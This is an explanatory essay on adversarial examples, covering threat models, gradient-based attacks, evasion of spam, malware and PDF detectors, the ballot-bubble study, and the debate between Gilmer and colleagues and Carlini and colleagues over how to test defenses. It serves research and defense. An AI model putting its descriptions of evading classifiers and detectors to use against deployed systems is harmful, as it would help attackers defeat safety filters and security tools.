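# Adversarial Examples as a Security Problem and as a Scientific Problem

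## What adversarial examples are and who began studying them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. In the best-known cases, someone changes a photograph's colour values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a program that had correctly recognized the object in the photograph now identifies it as something else, such as an ostrich. Junk emails that get past a spam filter because the sender misspelled a few telltale words are an older kind of adversarial example.

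Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that take an input (for an image, a long list of numbers) and return one label from a fixed set. Training adjusts a classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower its loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are on labelled examples. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set, a collection of examples not used in training. The result is a fair guide to later performance only if later inputs come from the same source as the test set, and an attacker's inputs may not. Goodfellow explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a lecture to security researchers, that an attacker can search for unusual inputs and, after finding one that works, send it every time.

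### Two discoveries in 2013

The ostrich example comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which is about the odd behaviour of neural networks, the layered models that had just begun to do very well at image recognition. The paper does not involve an attacker. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by the security researchers Biggio and Roli (2017), the group was trying to find out which characteristics of an object a network had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network label it differently. They expected to see the background or the object's shape alter, but hardly anything visible changed.

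In symbols, they took an image x with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation r that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where f is the classifier and m the number of values in the image. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimizer. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. On AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 steps that a colour value can take.

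Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth as strong, optimized against a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

They also found that the examples carried over to other networks, though this effect is easy to overstate. They split the digit images into two halves and trained a network on each. Examples built for one network raised the other's error rate to 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that strength still produced only 2.7%. Two networks with no training images in common were therefore vulnerable to some of the same examples. It was unclear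 why a network that generalizes well, meaning that it does well on inputs it has not seen, would misclassify images indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They guessed that the adversarial inputs are so rare that a test set never contains them, yet so densely spread that one lies near almost every image, but they left the question open.

People who built spam filters began studying the problem nearly ten years earlier. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed how to evade a linear spam filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. An attacker who starts with the words that have the largest weights needs to change only a few, so the message stays readable. Spammers were already using a cruder version of this. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images, and when filters began extracting the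 text, spammers added noise to the images.

For a while, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. But their attack suited linear detectors, so its failure showed little about how a better attack would do. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, presented a better attack the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (cited here as 2017, the date of its online copy).

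Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that classified PDF files by counting keywords in their structure. An attacker can freely add to a malicious file but cannot easily delete parts without breaking it, so they allowed only additions and capped their number. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past a linear detector. Neural networks seemed harder to fool at first, because the search found no slope to follow, but the attack worked much better once the researchers added a term that made the files resemble legitimate ones. It worked nearly as well when the attacker had only a copy of the detector, trained on 100 sample files labelled by querying the original. The paper also includes a handwritten 3 that is misclassified as a 7, but only as a toy illustration.

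The two groups set up their searches differently because they had different purposes. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that flips the label. Biggio and colleagues set a maximum distance from the original file and looked for the most confident error within it. They pointed out that an input that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop by moving the boundary slightly. Biggio and Roli later wrote that the field's main misconception about such attacks was that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Minimal changes show how sensitive a model is, but an attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works.

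### Two definitions

Szegedy's group named the phenomenon, and the name came to refer to the kind of example they studied. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined adversarial examples as dataset examples with small, deliberately worst-case perturbations that make a model give a confident wrong answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the slight modification in their definition. In the same abstract, they called such inputs a security concern because an attacker could use them even without access to the model. A definition from the study of neural networks was by then being used to describe a security threat.

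OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake." The input no longer has to be a slightly altered version of an original image. Goodfellow, who had coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, recommended this definition a year later, while conceding that the field had no agreed one. To illustrate it, he photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, because he wanted a strange setting that would fool the model. The photograph counts as an adversarial example even though it involves no perturbation. He also stressed that an adversarial example may fail to fool the model. If only successful attacks qualified, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

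Under the broad definition, defending against adversarial examples means defending against whatever an attacker might submit. Under the narrow one, the model's answer only has to stay stable around inputs it already handles correctly. This is a much more tractable problem, but solving it may not give a spam filter the protection it needs.

### The small-perturbation threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, insisted on one even for work with no security purpose, since without it nobody can say what would refute a claim of robustness. Most papers on image classifiers use the same one. The attacker receives a random test image x with true label y, and may add any perturbation δ whose size is at most ε. The aim is to make the loss L as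 large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the double bars denote an ℓp norm, which measures the size of δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, calculated over all the values in the image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker change every value in the image, as long as each change is small.

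Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This limit is common for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple explanation of how such small changes can matter. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have an average size of m. An attacker who shifts every value by 8/255, each in the direction that favours the wrong answer, moves the total by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. Moving about 96 values from one end of the scale to the other would have the same effect. Random noise pushes the total in both directions and mostly cancels out. The researchers hypothesised that deep networks behave linearly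 enough for the same sum to explain their errors.

Goodfellow explained the limit ε on the size of the change as a way to make scoring automatic, though many people think it is there to keep the change from being noticed. Scoring a model on altered images requires their correct labels, and paying people to label every image is slow and expensive. If the change is small enough, the original label still holds and a computer can do the scoring. He therefore wanted ε to be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. He called the whole arrangement a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of a real attack.

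Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and every detail of any defense. A black-box attacker lacks these and has to query the model or guess at it, usually by building attacks on a substitute model and relying on them to work on the target too. Researchers use "black-box" loosely for anything from unlimited queries to none, so results under that name are hard to compare. Tests of defenses usually assume white-box access, since a model that withstands an attacker who knows everything will also withstand one who knows less.

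A white-box attacker finds δ much as training finds the parameters, by using the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and steps in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input, and steps along it to increase the loss. If a step takes the image outside the permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point and continues. This method is usually called projected gradient descent, even though it increases the loss, and researchers often run it from several random starting points. It is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

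### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each image that ε allows. Public leaderboards such as RobustBench later ranked models by robust accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained an ordinary network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% clean accuracy. An attack using a single gradient step, with a large ε of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

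Their remedy was adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried with one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack from the previous formula. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it reduces the average loss after the attack. In practice, the computer attacks each batch of training images using the model's current parameters, then updates the parameters on the attacked images with their original labels. The attacks have to be recomputed each time because the model keeps changing, and they have to be strong. With a large ε, networks trained against one-step attacks learned to resist those but showed no resistance to longer searches. Small networks trained against strong attacks ended up giving the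 same answer to every image.

In 2017 results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the adversarially trained network reached 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its accuracy under attack was lower when the attack took more steps: 56.1% for a one-step attack, 50.0% for seven steps and 45.8% for twenty. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it.

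### What the experiment is for

Mądry and colleagues opened their paper with self-driving cars and malware, and a paragraph later remarked that the same errors show that models do not learn the underlying concepts robustly. These are different reasons to study adversarial examples, and the same experiment can serve both. Researchers who treat the digit reader's drop from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy as a security vulnerability need to find out who would want to fool it, whether that person would respect the limit ε, and what would stop them. They can also treat the drop as a worst-case measurement, which is of interest even without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues observed that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion, whereas a deliberate search may find it. The next step is then to search harder or prove that there is nothing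 left to find. If researchers instead treat the result as a finding about generalization, they need to investigate what the network had been using to read digits so well, and a defense that raises robust accuracy without explaining this leaves their main question unanswered.

Researchers hold four main views of adversarial examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that security work should start from what plausible attackers can do, and that such attackers are rarely restricted to changing a random test image by at most 8/255 per pixel. Carlini and colleagues defended the small-perturbation test as a minimum, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers, though passing is much weaker evidence that a model is secure. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that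 the perturbations alter patterns that do predict the label, so adversarial examples show what networks learn from data. Others see adversarial examples as ordinary test errors, the ones nearest to a given image among the many that any imperfect classifier makes on noisy or unfamiliar images, and would rather reduce the overall error rate.

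## The view that research should start from real attackers

In a 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues criticized a body of work that one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to start. They found well over fifty recent papers on defenses that relied on the small-perturbation threat model. Many presented small perturbations as a serious danger to deployed systems, but hardly any described a system that someone would want to attack in this way. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no paper that had used this threat model to secure a real system.

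They objected to claims of security that were not based on a plausible attacker. They did not object to older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, or to people who study small perturbations for reasons other than security. They also did not think this weakness was unique to machine learning, since attackers can fool handwritten rules and human guards too.

### What an attacker is free to submit

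In their scheme, a description of an attack covers the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the model and the order of play. When attackers must commit to a method first, the defender can train on samples of their attacks, but when the defender must commit first, attackers can search for inputs that the finished model gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues focused mostly on the action space, the set of inputs an attacker can submit, and distinguished five kinds.

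| Action space | Where the attacker starts | What the input has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random example from the data | No person can tell it from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random example from the data | It still shows the same thing, such as the same person |
| Non-suspicious input | Anywhere | It looks or sounds to a person like a genuine input |
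| Content-constrained input | Anywhere | It delivers some payload, such as an advertisement or working malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anywhere | Nothing |

In their example of a content-preserving attack, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that compares streams with the copyrighted original. The fight has to stay watchable, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping, a thick border or footage of a television screen. Pirates already use all of these methods. A person who posts intimate pictures of someone to harass them faces a similar constraint, since the victim has to remain recognizable.

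For non-suspicious inputs, they imagined a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent but makes a voice assistant unlock a house. They admitted that this example requires the assistant not to confirm the command aloud, and someone to be in the room who would be alarmed by a stranger noise. Their other example is more natural. A group of people are on a list of faces banned from a building, and guards watch the entrance for odd behaviour. Any member may try to get in, wearing any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face, so there is no original image from which to measure a perturbation.

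Email spam is the standard example of a content-constrained attack. Spammers want an advertisement to arrive and do not care what else the message contains, so they create their images from scratch. An example of an unconstrained attack is a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition, because the thief can hold anything in front of the camera.

### Whether any attack has to be invisible

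Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service worth attacking where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, meaning a change that a person cannot see. Attackers often gain from subtlety, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. But an attacker whose subtle attempt fails can make a bigger change or start from a different input. Gilmer and colleagues thought that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in the name of security should give at least one good example of an attacker bound by them.

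They added that an ℓp limit would describe such an attacker poorly even if one were found. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any ℓp norm. Two altered images can also lie at the same ℓ2 distance from a photograph even though one looks almost untouched and the other plainly damaged.

Later that year, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied directly in *AdVersarial*, arguing that the small-perturbation threat model perfectly fits ad blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so an ad network can download it and study it fully. The network has to get a particular advertisement through and cannot keep trying new ones until one evades detection. It also does not want to spoil the page for the reader. The researchers imperceptibly altered advertisements, logos and page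 content to mislead all seven visual detectors they tested.

The claim that the attacker has a fixed starting point is convincing, since an ad network has to show what its client paid for. It is less clear that the change must be invisible, because readers have never seen the original advertisement and a faint texture would do no harm if it looked like part of the design. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this may be a content-preserving attack by someone with good reasons to avoid notice.

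*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical attacker who takes over a ballot printer and adds faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate's name. The voter sees an empty bubble, but the counting software reads it as filled. If the voter skips that race, the candidate gains a vote. If the voter picks the opponent, the ballot appears to contain two votes, and officials may discard it. The noise does have to be nearly invisible in this case, because the voter can compare the altered bubble with clean ones on the same sheet.

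The researchers printed and scanned 144,000 altered bubbles. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations were the most effective digitally, but after printing, ℓ1 or ℓ2 perturbations were the most effective, depending on the model. The researchers did not attack any model used in American elections, and people counting the same ballots by hand would presumably read the bubbles as empty.

Near-invisible attacks therefore have some plausible uses that Gilmer and colleagues had not found by 2018. They had acknowledged that such uses might exist, and asked anyone who found one to study that case in detail rather than use it to justify ℓp research in general. The ballot experiment supports this advice, because a defender who prepared only for the ℓ∞ attacks would have prepared for the wrong ones.

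### Knocking over the stop sign

The most common justification in papers on defenses was the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues asked what someone who wanted to cause a crash at a junction would actually do. One option is to design an adversarial pattern, which takes machine learning expertise and considerable effort. The pattern has to keep working as the light, distance and viewing angle change, and it may not transfer from the attacker's model to the car's. The best-known demonstration, by Evtimov and colleagues in 2017, used visibly altered signs, so it did not follow the small-perturbation rules.

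The attacker could also put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over, which already happens to stop signs, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle.

Self-driving cars have to cope with signs that the wind has blown down, junctions where somebody forgot to put a sign, and pedestrians whose T-shirts have road signs printed on them. Sign detectors also miss some ordinary signs. Developers therefore need a control system that stays safe when the detector fails. Such a system should also keep a perturbed sign from causing a crash, and without one an attacker doesn't need perturbations. A detector that resists tiny perturbations but misses more ordinary signs could make the car more dangerous.

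The argument is weaker against an attacker who wants the attack to last. People report a fallen sign and someone repairs it, while a subtly altered one might stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that subtlety can strengthen this attack. But this attacker can still choose which sign to alter and can alter it as much as passers-by will tolerate, which may be far more than ε allows.

They treated the other stock examples in the same way:

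- **Malware.** Some defense papers limit how many of a program's measured features the attacker may change, starting from a randomly chosen malicious file. Real authors can rewrite the whole program as long as it still does its work, and the skilled ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomize the code that unlocks it.
- **Face recognition.** Sharif and colleagues had designed patterned glasses that let the wearer pass for someone else. At a checkpoint with a guard, an intruder would do better with a good prosthetic disguise, because it fools the guard as well as the camera.
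- **Licence plates and cheques.** A misread plate only guarantees that a person will look at the photograph, so drivers would prefer a spray that spoils the photograph for people too. An altered cheque fails once a bank teller compares the image with the amount paid, and ordinary forgery does not have that weakness.

### A robust digit reader outside its limit

A defense built for unrealistic rules might still help against realistic attackers. When Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced the ℓp game, he hoped that whatever solved this toy problem would also solve harder ones. In practice, the best defenses came from optimizing the ℓp score directly.

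Gilmer and colleagues tested the most respected of these defenses, the adversarially trained digit reader of Mądry and colleagues. Nobody had yet broken it within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, despite many attempts. Gilmer's group replaced the limit with the requirement that the image still clearly show the original digit, just as the harasser's pictures must show the victim. They defined the foreground of each image as every pixel within two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, of a bright pixel (one with a value above 0.7), and let the attack change all other pixels freely. The digits stayed legible, and the model's accuracy fell to 0%.

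A cruder attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and position, and tried again if the model still got the digit right. It used no information about the model's parameters, design or training data. The median number of tries before an error was 6.

The authors called the first result unsurprising, and it does not contradict anything that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. Raising ε would not have helped, because the altered backgrounds are so far from the originals that an ℓp limit large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, and no classifier can be right about all of those. Resisting small changes may still be a minimum requirement for security, but it gave little protection against someone who drew lines on the picture.

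David Evans, a computer security researcher at the University of Virginia, had reached a related conclusion by examining the definition of adversarial examples. In *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, a lecture at the same workshop where Goodfellow spoke, Evans (2018) found three faults in defining them by distance. First, every model that separates classes has boundaries with inputs close to them, so finding such inputs does not reveal a defect. Second, the limit on the attacker's strength is unnatural. Third, the definition treats all adversarial examples as equally valuable.

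He supported the last point with query counts from real searches. On CIFAR-10, an attack that could only query the model needed about 60,000 queries per image on average. For the 20 easiest images, it needed fewer than 16,000. An attacker who can pick the image will pick an easy one, whereas robust accuracy weights every image equally.

Evans proposed a definition based on what the input does. Starting from an input x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

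$$f(x') = t \quad \text{and} \quad B(x') = B(x)$$

where f is the classifier, t the label that the attacker wants, and B the behaviour that matters in the world. For malware, B is what happens when the victim opens the file. The two inputs do not have to resemble each other in any other way.

Evans and his collaborators based an attack on this definition. They took 500 malicious PDF files and randomly deleted, inserted or replaced parts of each one. They opened every variant in a vulnerable copy of Adobe Reader on a virtual machine to check that it still caused harm, then made further changes to the variants that the detector rated least malicious. Some files needed complicated changes to evade the detector, but a single insertion, copied from a harmless file, was enough for 162 of the 500.

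Evans argued that definitions also shape defenses. If the attacker may make only small changes, an obvious defense is to erase them, for instance by reducing the number of grey levels in an image, and to raise an alarm if the model's answer shifts. His group built such a detector for handwritten digits that caught 98.2% of adversarial inputs with false alarms below 4%, though attackers who know about the filter can include it in their search. He concluded that defenders should work from a clear account of the adversary's goals and abilities instead of trying to stop particular attacks.

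### The test-set attack

The simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues described involves no perturbation. The attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then uses that input. The small-perturbation rules permit this, because a change of zero is smaller than ε. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, since each made some errors on its test set.

Many defenses also increase errors on unmodified data. Gilmer and colleagues listed eleven papers in which the defended model made more of these errors than the undefended one. If the error rate is r, an attacker who tries random unmodified inputs needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. For the two CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, that means about 8 tries against the adversarially trained one and about 21 against the ordinary one. Gilmer and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to assume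 that lower accuracy on unmodified data makes a system less secure, unless they could argue otherwise for a particular use.

People with no training in machine learning carry out a similar attack for fun. The phone app Not Hotdog tells users whether a photograph contains a hot dog. A Twitter search for its failures found that users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

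The attack also shows that robust accuracy, which people often describe as a worst-case measure, is worst-case only in the choice of perturbation. It averages over randomly chosen starting images, but a real attacker may be able to choose the image too.

### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument and explained why in a short subsection. His co-authors had suggested that a classifier should be easier to attack if its mistakes fill a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow replied that volume is mostly irrelevant to security. An attack with a single gradient step produces one altered image for each original. Together these images have zero volume, but an attacker can compute them quickly, and nearly all of them fool an undefended model. He thought it mattered more whether errors are easy to find, whether the attacker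 can repeat them, and whether different models share them, since shared errors allow attacks on a model the attacker has never seen.

Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, turned the disagreement into arithmetic. Suppose that an attacker may submit m inputs, looks for one mistake, and then repeats it. The model's error rate under this attack is

$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

With a clean error rate of 2% and 10,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error and can then repeat it for the remaining inputs, which gives an error rate of about 99.5%. To keep that rate below 5%, the clean error rate would have to be about one in 10,000. On many tasks no classifier could achieve this, because some inputs are ambiguous. Reducing test error is therefore a poor defense against an attacker who can repeat a mistake. Adversarial training doesn't help either, because it usually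 leaves the clean error rate unchanged or raises it.

Adding randomness to the model's answers offers limited protection. If the correct label is not the model's most likely answer for some input, the attacker can keep submitting that input and succeed at least half the time. Goodfellow recommended models that keep changing after deployment, so that an input that caused a mistake once may not cause it again. He proposed this as a direction for research and did not claim to have a working defense.

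Both sides of the disagreement can be right, depending on how much the attacker risks by failing. Goodfellow's own examples show both cases. A person who tries to enter a guarded building in patterned glasses risks arrest each time, so a low error rate deters them. It is therefore useful to measure the share of faces that glasses can disguise, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. Someone testing fake videos against a detector can upload dozens from anonymous accounts and lose nothing, so it hardly matters whether they need 8 tries or 21.

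### How often attacks must come

In the same subsection, Goodfellow pointed to a way of deciding when a robust model is worth its lost accuracy. Suppose that the robust model is a points less accurate than the ordinary model on clean inputs and b points more accurate on attacked ones. If attackers supply a share p of all inputs, the robust model gains pb points overall and loses (1 − p)a. It comes out ahead when

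$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If a defense lowers accuracy by 8 points on clean inputs and raises it by 42 points under attack, a company that expects attackers to supply less than 16% of its inputs, or 8/(8 + 42), would make fewer errors with the ordinary model.

The paper reports a threshold of 7.1% for the defense in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). The method is a form of adversarial training that also rewards the network for giving similar internal scores to an image and its attacked version. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, its reported accuracy under white-box attack was 27.9%, compared with 0.7% for ordinary training. If the threshold is based on these figures, the defense lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. In the same comparison, plain adversarial training was not the best choice on ImageNet at any share of attacks,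 even though it had higher clean accuracy than the new method and resisted attacks better than the ordinary model.

The calculation assumes that all errors do equal damage. If an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold in the first example drops from 16% to about 2%. The calculation also assumes that attacks are equally frequent whichever model is in use, but Goodfellow remarked in his 2018 lecture that attackers may prefer the more vulnerable one. Finally, it assumes that attackers stay within the threat model in which b was measured.

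Even within that threat model, b is hard to know, because a stronger attack may reduce it. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the models that Kannan and colleagues had released. The original tests had used attacks of up to 10 steps. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, about the same as with no defense. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. For the released models, b was close to zero, so the threshold was close to 100% and the defense lowered accuracy for almost no benefit.

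### What counts as progress

Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers either describe a realistic attacker, preferably one who already exists, and test defenses against everything that attacker can do, or keep studying small perturbations for a reason other than security, such as learning how networks generalize. They did not object to the second kind of research, and thought that presenting it as a contribution to machine learning might suit many of the people doing it. Goodfellow added in a footnote that it may later help security.

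For security research, their example of good work was a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to cope with deliberate misspellings. A determined spammer could still beat it, but it stopped an attack that people were using at the time. This kind of progress is specific to particular attacks, may not last, and does not produce a single score for ranking models. It also depends on knowing what attackers do, which later researchers tried to find out by surveying practitioners and studying real attacks.

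The authors also wanted defenders to start with unsophisticated attackers. Researchers had already shown that 18 published defenses were weaker than their inventors believed, and the authors expected more such findings because the worst perturbation within an ℓp limit is in general very hard to compute. They suggested collecting many kinds of change that preserve an image's content, such as lines, noise and rotations, and keeping some of them out of training. A model's accuracy on the withheld kinds gives a rough idea of how it will handle a trick that nobody anticipated. This accuracy is easier to measure reliably than worst-case performance, though the authors conceded that it would not establish whether a model can withstand an intelligent adversary.

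Some of the best defenses may leave the classifier unchanged. A voice assistant can sound a tone whenever it receives a command, so that users notice hidden commands. Apple's face recognition uses a depth map as well as a photograph, which makes some forgeries harder. A leaderboard that scores only the classifier would not reflect either defense.

Two months later, a group that again included Goodfellow proposed a more ambitious standard. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest with no limit on perturbations. A model has to tell birds from bicycles. It may decline to answer when it is unsure, but it must answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. Attackers receive the complete model and may submit any picture. If a panel of people unanimously agrees that the picture shows a bird and the model confidently calls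 it a bicycle, the defense loses. The main prize goes to the first defense that survives for 90 days. Small gains in average accuracy don't count, because one confident mistake is enough to lose.

*Position* (2025) repeated the complaint, arguing that research on certified defenses, which come with a proof of robustness, is poorly aligned with the security of actual models. Researchers were also still looking for a better measure than ℓp distance. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reported that robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard had levelled off, and criticized ℓp limits for treating every direction of change alike and every image alike. A better measure would have to permit a large change to a digit's background but forbid a small one that turns a 3 into an 8. Gilmer and colleagues had already noted that some of the best available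 measures of whether two images show the same thing are themselves neural networks, and so may be open to the attacks they would help to measure.

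## The view that small perturbations are a sound test of worst-case security

A year after the paper on real attackers, Goodfellow helped Carlini, Mądry and others write a 2019 guide to testing defenses. They called the small-perturbation threat model "highly limited" and an imperfect match for real threats, but still thought it worth working on because its rules are precise enough for an experiment to prove a defender wrong.

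### Three reasons to look for the worst case

The guide gives three common reasons for testing a model with adversarial examples. The first is to stop someone who gains from the model's mistakes, such as a person trying to get an obscene picture past a filter. The guide also mentions altered road signs, but acknowledges in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to attack self-driving cars. The two papers more or less agree on that example.

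The second reason applies even if nobody attacks the system, because random testing seldom exposes rare faults. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, the chance of seeing a failure in a million trials is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}\approx 0.0009995$$

or just under 0.1%. A tester would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of catching the fault. Carlini put the case for a deliberate search to a conference of alignment researchers in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: if randomness alone could make a system fail, someone trying to make it fail would have succeeded.

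If a determined adversary fails, accidents are unlikely, but an adversary's success is weak evidence of how often accidents will happen. Szegedy's digit classifiers, for instance, were far more accurate on images with heavy random noise than on images with faint optimized perturbations. A failed attack is also evidence only about the kinds of changes the adversary was allowed to try. A classifier that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail in fog. The guide therefore advises people who test for accidents to choose a threat model that covers the variation they are worried about.

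The third reason is to measure how far machines are from human ability. On many image collections, classifiers are about as accurate as people, yet an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways, so they treated robustness to such attacks as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy. They added that people who see an image only briefly also seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

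*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small study in which people correctly labelled about 90% of CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks. The researchers attributed the remaining 10% to images whose original label no longer fitted after the attack. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target, and Goodfellow's assumption that a small enough change preserves the label does not hold for every image. From the trend in existing models, the researchers estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

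### Rules that can prove a defender wrong

The claim that a model is robust is testable only if it specifies precisely what the attacker may do. If the attacker may do anything, the claim is trivially false, because the attacker can replace the cat in a picture with a dog or tamper with the network's stored parameters. If the limits are vague, the defender can dismiss any successful attack as the wrong kind. An example of a testable claim is that no ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 brings accuracy on a given test set below 50%. Producing enough misclassified images within that limit would refute it.

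The rules also apply to attackers. If a paper claims robustness up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, an attack that exceeds that distance does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues considered such attacks useful research because they can show that a defense has little practical value, but did not count them as breaks. By this standard, Gilmer's group did not break Mądry's digit reader when they drew lines across the digits.

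### What follows from failing the test

The guide's case for the test as a minimum rests on the claim that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. The authors did not spell out an argument, but a simple one is available. Let S be the set of changes that a real attacker can make. If S includes every perturbation of size up to ε, then

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

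because having more options never hurts the attacker. A model that does badly on the right-hand side must do at least as badly on the left, and a good result on the right guarantees nothing about the left.

The inequality is beyond dispute, but it helps only if real attackers can find the perturbation and deliver it. Many of them have no access to the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) considered an attacker who knows the type of defense but not its parameters, and so must attack a substitute model. They reported that the detectors they studied failed in this setting too.

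But attacks built on one network often fail against another. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) remarked that the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, since two networks with the same design can differ a great deal internally. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) therefore treated the matter as an open question and tested nine defenses against attackers of varying strength who lacked full access, because a defense may fail against someone who knows everything about it and still stop someone who doesn't.

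Carlini and colleagues answered with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that requires a system to stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works and lacks only a key. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. A network's parameters also make a poor secret, because replacing them means retraining the network, and some adversarial examples will probably work on the new one too.

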